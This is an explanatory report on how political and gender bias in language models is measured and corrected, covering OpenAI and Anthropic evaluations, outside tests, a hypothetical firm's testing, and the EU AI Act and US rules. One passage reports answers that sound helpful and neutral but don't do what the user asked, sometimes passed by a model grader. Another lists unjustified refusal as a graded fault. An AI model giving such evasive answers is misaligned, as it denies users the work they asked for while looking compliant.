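Developers have put particular effort into correcting political bias, and two have published how they measure it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five positions between charged liberal and charged conservative. A grader, GPT-5, scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

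- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, where liberal wording biased the answers more than conservative wording did. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, whose worst score was 0.138. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers, because most conversations are about something else. If one response in 1,000 dealt with a divisive political question, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the responses to such questions.

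Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a correction for political bias and a test for it. The company instructs Claude in the prompt to be balanced, and it uses reinforcement learning to reward traits such as answering so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests for two essays on health care, each supporting a different party's policy. Claude's answers to a pair count as even-handed if they are similar in depth, engagement and evidence.

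| Model | Even-handed pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' instructions in the prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic notes that such instructions can noticeably change the result, so differences in the table may come from the instructions as well as the models.

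The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of a sample, compared with 85% in a similar exercise with human raters. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. High agreement between models may also mean that they miss the same problems.

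The companies had political as well as technical reasons to publish. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic released its results as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". In October 2026, Anthropic announced a score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from a machine-run news site, objected that the pages it had checked didn't state the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result. In the site's own test, an outside model judged two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Thirty-six pairs are too few to check the claim, since a model with a true rate of 92% would pass all of them about one time in 20.

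Tests by outsiders disagree more than the developers' scores would suggest:

- The Washington Post asked leading models about divisive issues and found that they consistently favored left-leaning arguments, according to KTRH's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026).
- Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, reported on an analysis in which six chatbots handled political questions very differently, some with a clear partisan slant.
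- Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) covers a test of six models on 107 Swedish issues. Across about 148,000 texts, the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favored no party. Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

These results can all be true. A model that writes equally good essays for both sides on request could still lean left when a user asks which side is right. The political center also varies by country, so a position near the center in Sweden may be well to the left in the United States. Anthropic's test mostly covers American debates and is limited to one answer at a time. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation, so its scores don't measure slant from retrieved pages.

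## Who controls each layer and what the law requires

If a test finds a political slant in a chatbot, the model's developer can retrain the model, but the companies that rent it can't, and most of them have no way to find out which data caused the slant. Where an organisation corrects a bias therefore depends on which layers it can change, as well as on what works best.

### Who can change what

In the table, a closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights on its own servers.

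| | Can change | Can usually see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Training data, post-training, default instructions and filters | The training data, weights and test results |
| Company renting a closed model | Its prompts, retrieval corpus, ranking and output checks | Its documents, the retrieved passages and the answers |
| Company running a downloaded model | All of those, plus the decoding rules, internal signals and weights | The weights, but often not the training data |
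| Outside auditor | Nothing | The answers |

There are exceptions. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, and some auditors negotiate better access.

If a company that rents a model says it can correct bias only in the output, that limit may come only from its contract. The model's developer could still change the post-training, or the data for the next version. The renting company also controls its own documents, a part of the data layer that the developer doesn't control.

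Cost gives developers their own reason to make corrections late. Post-training can take far less time than pretraining, as it did for Olmo 3, so repeating only that stage is much cheaper.

An auditor who sees only a chatbot's answers may be unable to tell which stage needs correcting. If the chatbot nearly always calls engineers "he", the model may have learned to do so from its training data, or a low temperature setting may be amplifying a milder skew. In the second case, raising the temperature would undo the amplification.

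### A firm with a rented model

Suppose a firm has an assistant that answers staff questions from its own documents, using a closed model. Employees often ask which courses to apply for, and the system sends their names with their questions. To test for gender bias, the firm writes 500 requests in two versions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and counts how often the assistant recommends a leadership course. The results might look like this:

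| What the model receives | Recommended to men | Recommended to women | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The request alone | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| The request and the usual documents | 62% | 42% | 20 points |
| The same, without profiles of past participants | 61% | 50% | 11 points |
| The same, with names removed from the requests | 55% | 55% | 0 points |

The documents widen the gap from 12 points to 20. The firm reads the retrieved passages and finds profiles of past participants, most of them men. Removing the profiles from the corpus reduces the gap to 11 points. The firm can't tell whether the remaining gap comes from pretraining or post-training, but it can stop sending names. The two versions of each request would then be identical, so only chance could produce a gap.

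Removing names won't help if the rest of the request reveals the group, for example by mentioning maternity leave. It also has no effect when someone asks for a description of a typical manager, because the gender then comes from the model. The firm may also be unable to run tests such as CrowS-Pairs, which require the model's probabilities.

For anything further back, the firm depends on its supplier. It should ask for:

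- the sources of the training data and how the developer filtered them
- the results of bias tests for each group and language, and how the developer ran them
- any instructions and filters that the supplier adds to the firm's requests
- notice before the model changes, with enough time to repeat the tests

The notice may matter most in practice, because an embedder tuned to cancel one model's bias can create the opposite bias in another model. A supplier's update could have the same effect even if the firm changes nothing.

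### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, attaches its heaviest duties to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and education. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

*Article 10* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. It must also suit the places and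 people the system is for.

Providers also have to consider their assumptions about what the data measures. A company that trains a hiring tool on managers' ratings, for example, would have to consider whether the ratings measure ability or only the managers' opinions. The article doesn't set a target distribution or require proof that the data is unbiased.

It is also unclear how to apply these rules to text. Görge and colleagues note that standards and codes of practice give little concrete guidance on finding and reducing bias in unstructured data. Existing tools such as Fairlearn mostly handle structured data, like tables of records, or a model's outputs.

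Article 10 doesn't mention documents that a system retrieves when it answers. These probably count as input data, which the Act defines broadly enough to include anything a system acquires and bases its output on. *Article 26* requires deployers to make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only as far as they control it. A firm that uses a system to search its own documents would therefore have this duty, and it can correct those documents.

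### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare how a system treats different ethnic groups, a company may need to know people's ethnicity. EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health, sexual orientation and some other characteristics. These restrictions do not cover sex or age.

The AI Act already had an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the exception to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the European Commission had proposed to allow this use wherever necessary, but lawmakers restored the stricter test of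 "strict necessity".

The exception, Article 4a, applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate for the task. The organisation must also secure the sensitive data, limit who can see it, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected, if not sooner. It must record why it needed the data.

Two of these conditions could cause problems for the firm with the rented model. Its invented requests are synthetic data, so it would have to explain why they weren't enough before using its employees' real ethnicity data. If it can't let other parties access that data, it may be unable to send it to a model on the supplier's servers or to an outside auditor.

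For the organisations that the Omnibus added, the exception is only a permission. The European Union states in the same article that the exception does not oblige them to look for bias.

### The new dates

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 10 and 26, from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 4a already allows companies to use sensitive data to prepare. Until the new dates, companies have no duty under Article 10, but discrimination law still applies to their decisions.

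Some systems will remain exempt after those dates. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool without meeting Article 10 until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the model inside the tool might count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

### Duties for data that a firm can't see

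If the firm's managers started using the assistant to decide whom to promote, the firm would be using a high-risk system. Once the duties apply, it would have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it this way. The firm is also the provider if it built the assistant itself. If it bought a finished assistant meant for other purposes, it becomes the provider by changing the purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. In both cases, the firm must meet the duties in Article 10 even though it has never seen the pretraining data.

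The Act addresses this by requiring suppliers to help. A company that sold the finished assistant must provide technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give the firm targeted access for testing. But if the seller clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system, it does not have to do any of this, and the firm would have the provider's duties without a right to the seller's help.

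If the firm built the assistant on a rented model, the firm and the model's supplier must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. It also clarified that suppliers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, are covered even if they release their models under an open-source licence. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, cautions that real supply chains are often much more complex than the roles in the Act suggest. For example, the firm might rent the model from a cloud company that didn't train it.

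Even a cooperative supplier may not share the training data. Developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on them about the type and origin of the data and how they curated it, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers to publish a summary of their training content. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025), in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, describe this as transparency "in aggregate rather than precision in detail". From such a summary, a firm using the model might learn that it was trained on news sites, but not how often those sites describe managers as men.

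These duties require the developer to disclose information about the data, but not to correct bias in it. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models on their own. So the developer, which could rebalance the data, only has to describe it, while the firm has to examine data that it can't see.

For systems developed without training a model, Article 10 covers only the testing data. A firm that rents a model could argue that this applies to it because it trained nothing itself, although someone else did train the model. The Commission's guidelines on these articles could settle the question.

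Regulators can see more than the firm or a private auditor. When the same company makes both the model and the system, the EU's AI Office usually supervises it. The office can inspect the company's premises, examine its data and appoint independent auditors. A national authority would normally supervise a promotion tool built on another company's model. Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can request documents through that authority, which can obtain them from the provider if necessary.

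### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Other rules apply to a system's results and don't require anyone to examine its training data. One is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have had the tools independently audited for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit.

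The auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects from each group, by sex and by race or ethnicity, and divides it by the highest group's share to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is $0.30/0.40=0.75$. An auditor can calculate this without seeing the model or its training data. The law sets no minimum ratio, and a low ratio doesn't by itself oblige the employer to change anything.

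An employer that wants to raise the ratio has limited options, even at the output layer. Since 1991, US federal law has prohibited employers from using different cutoff scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. That probably rules out separate thresholds like those Hardt and colleagues studied for lending. The employer could still change the threshold for everyone, stop using the tool or ask the vendor to change the model.

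### Ideological neutrality in US government purchases

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the order when they buy language models. Contracts must require models to be truthful about facts and ideologically neutral, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's letter *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows that at least one department was working on this in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

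The neutrality principle bars developers from "intentionally" building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Inherited bias usually isn't intentional, so a model that leans left only because its training data does might comply with this ban, though an agency could still object that the model isn't neutral. The memo doesn't define a neutral distribution of answers or set a passing score.

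Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and for a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about training, hidden instructions, filters and bias test results. They may ask whether the developer modified the model to comply with another government's rules, which could include corrections made for the AI Act. The memo advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as the weights.

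An agency can cancel a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. But many agencies buy through resellers, and Vought acknowledges that what a reseller can disclose or change depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. If the developer won't help, a reseller may be able to add its own instructions or filters, but it can't correct the training data.
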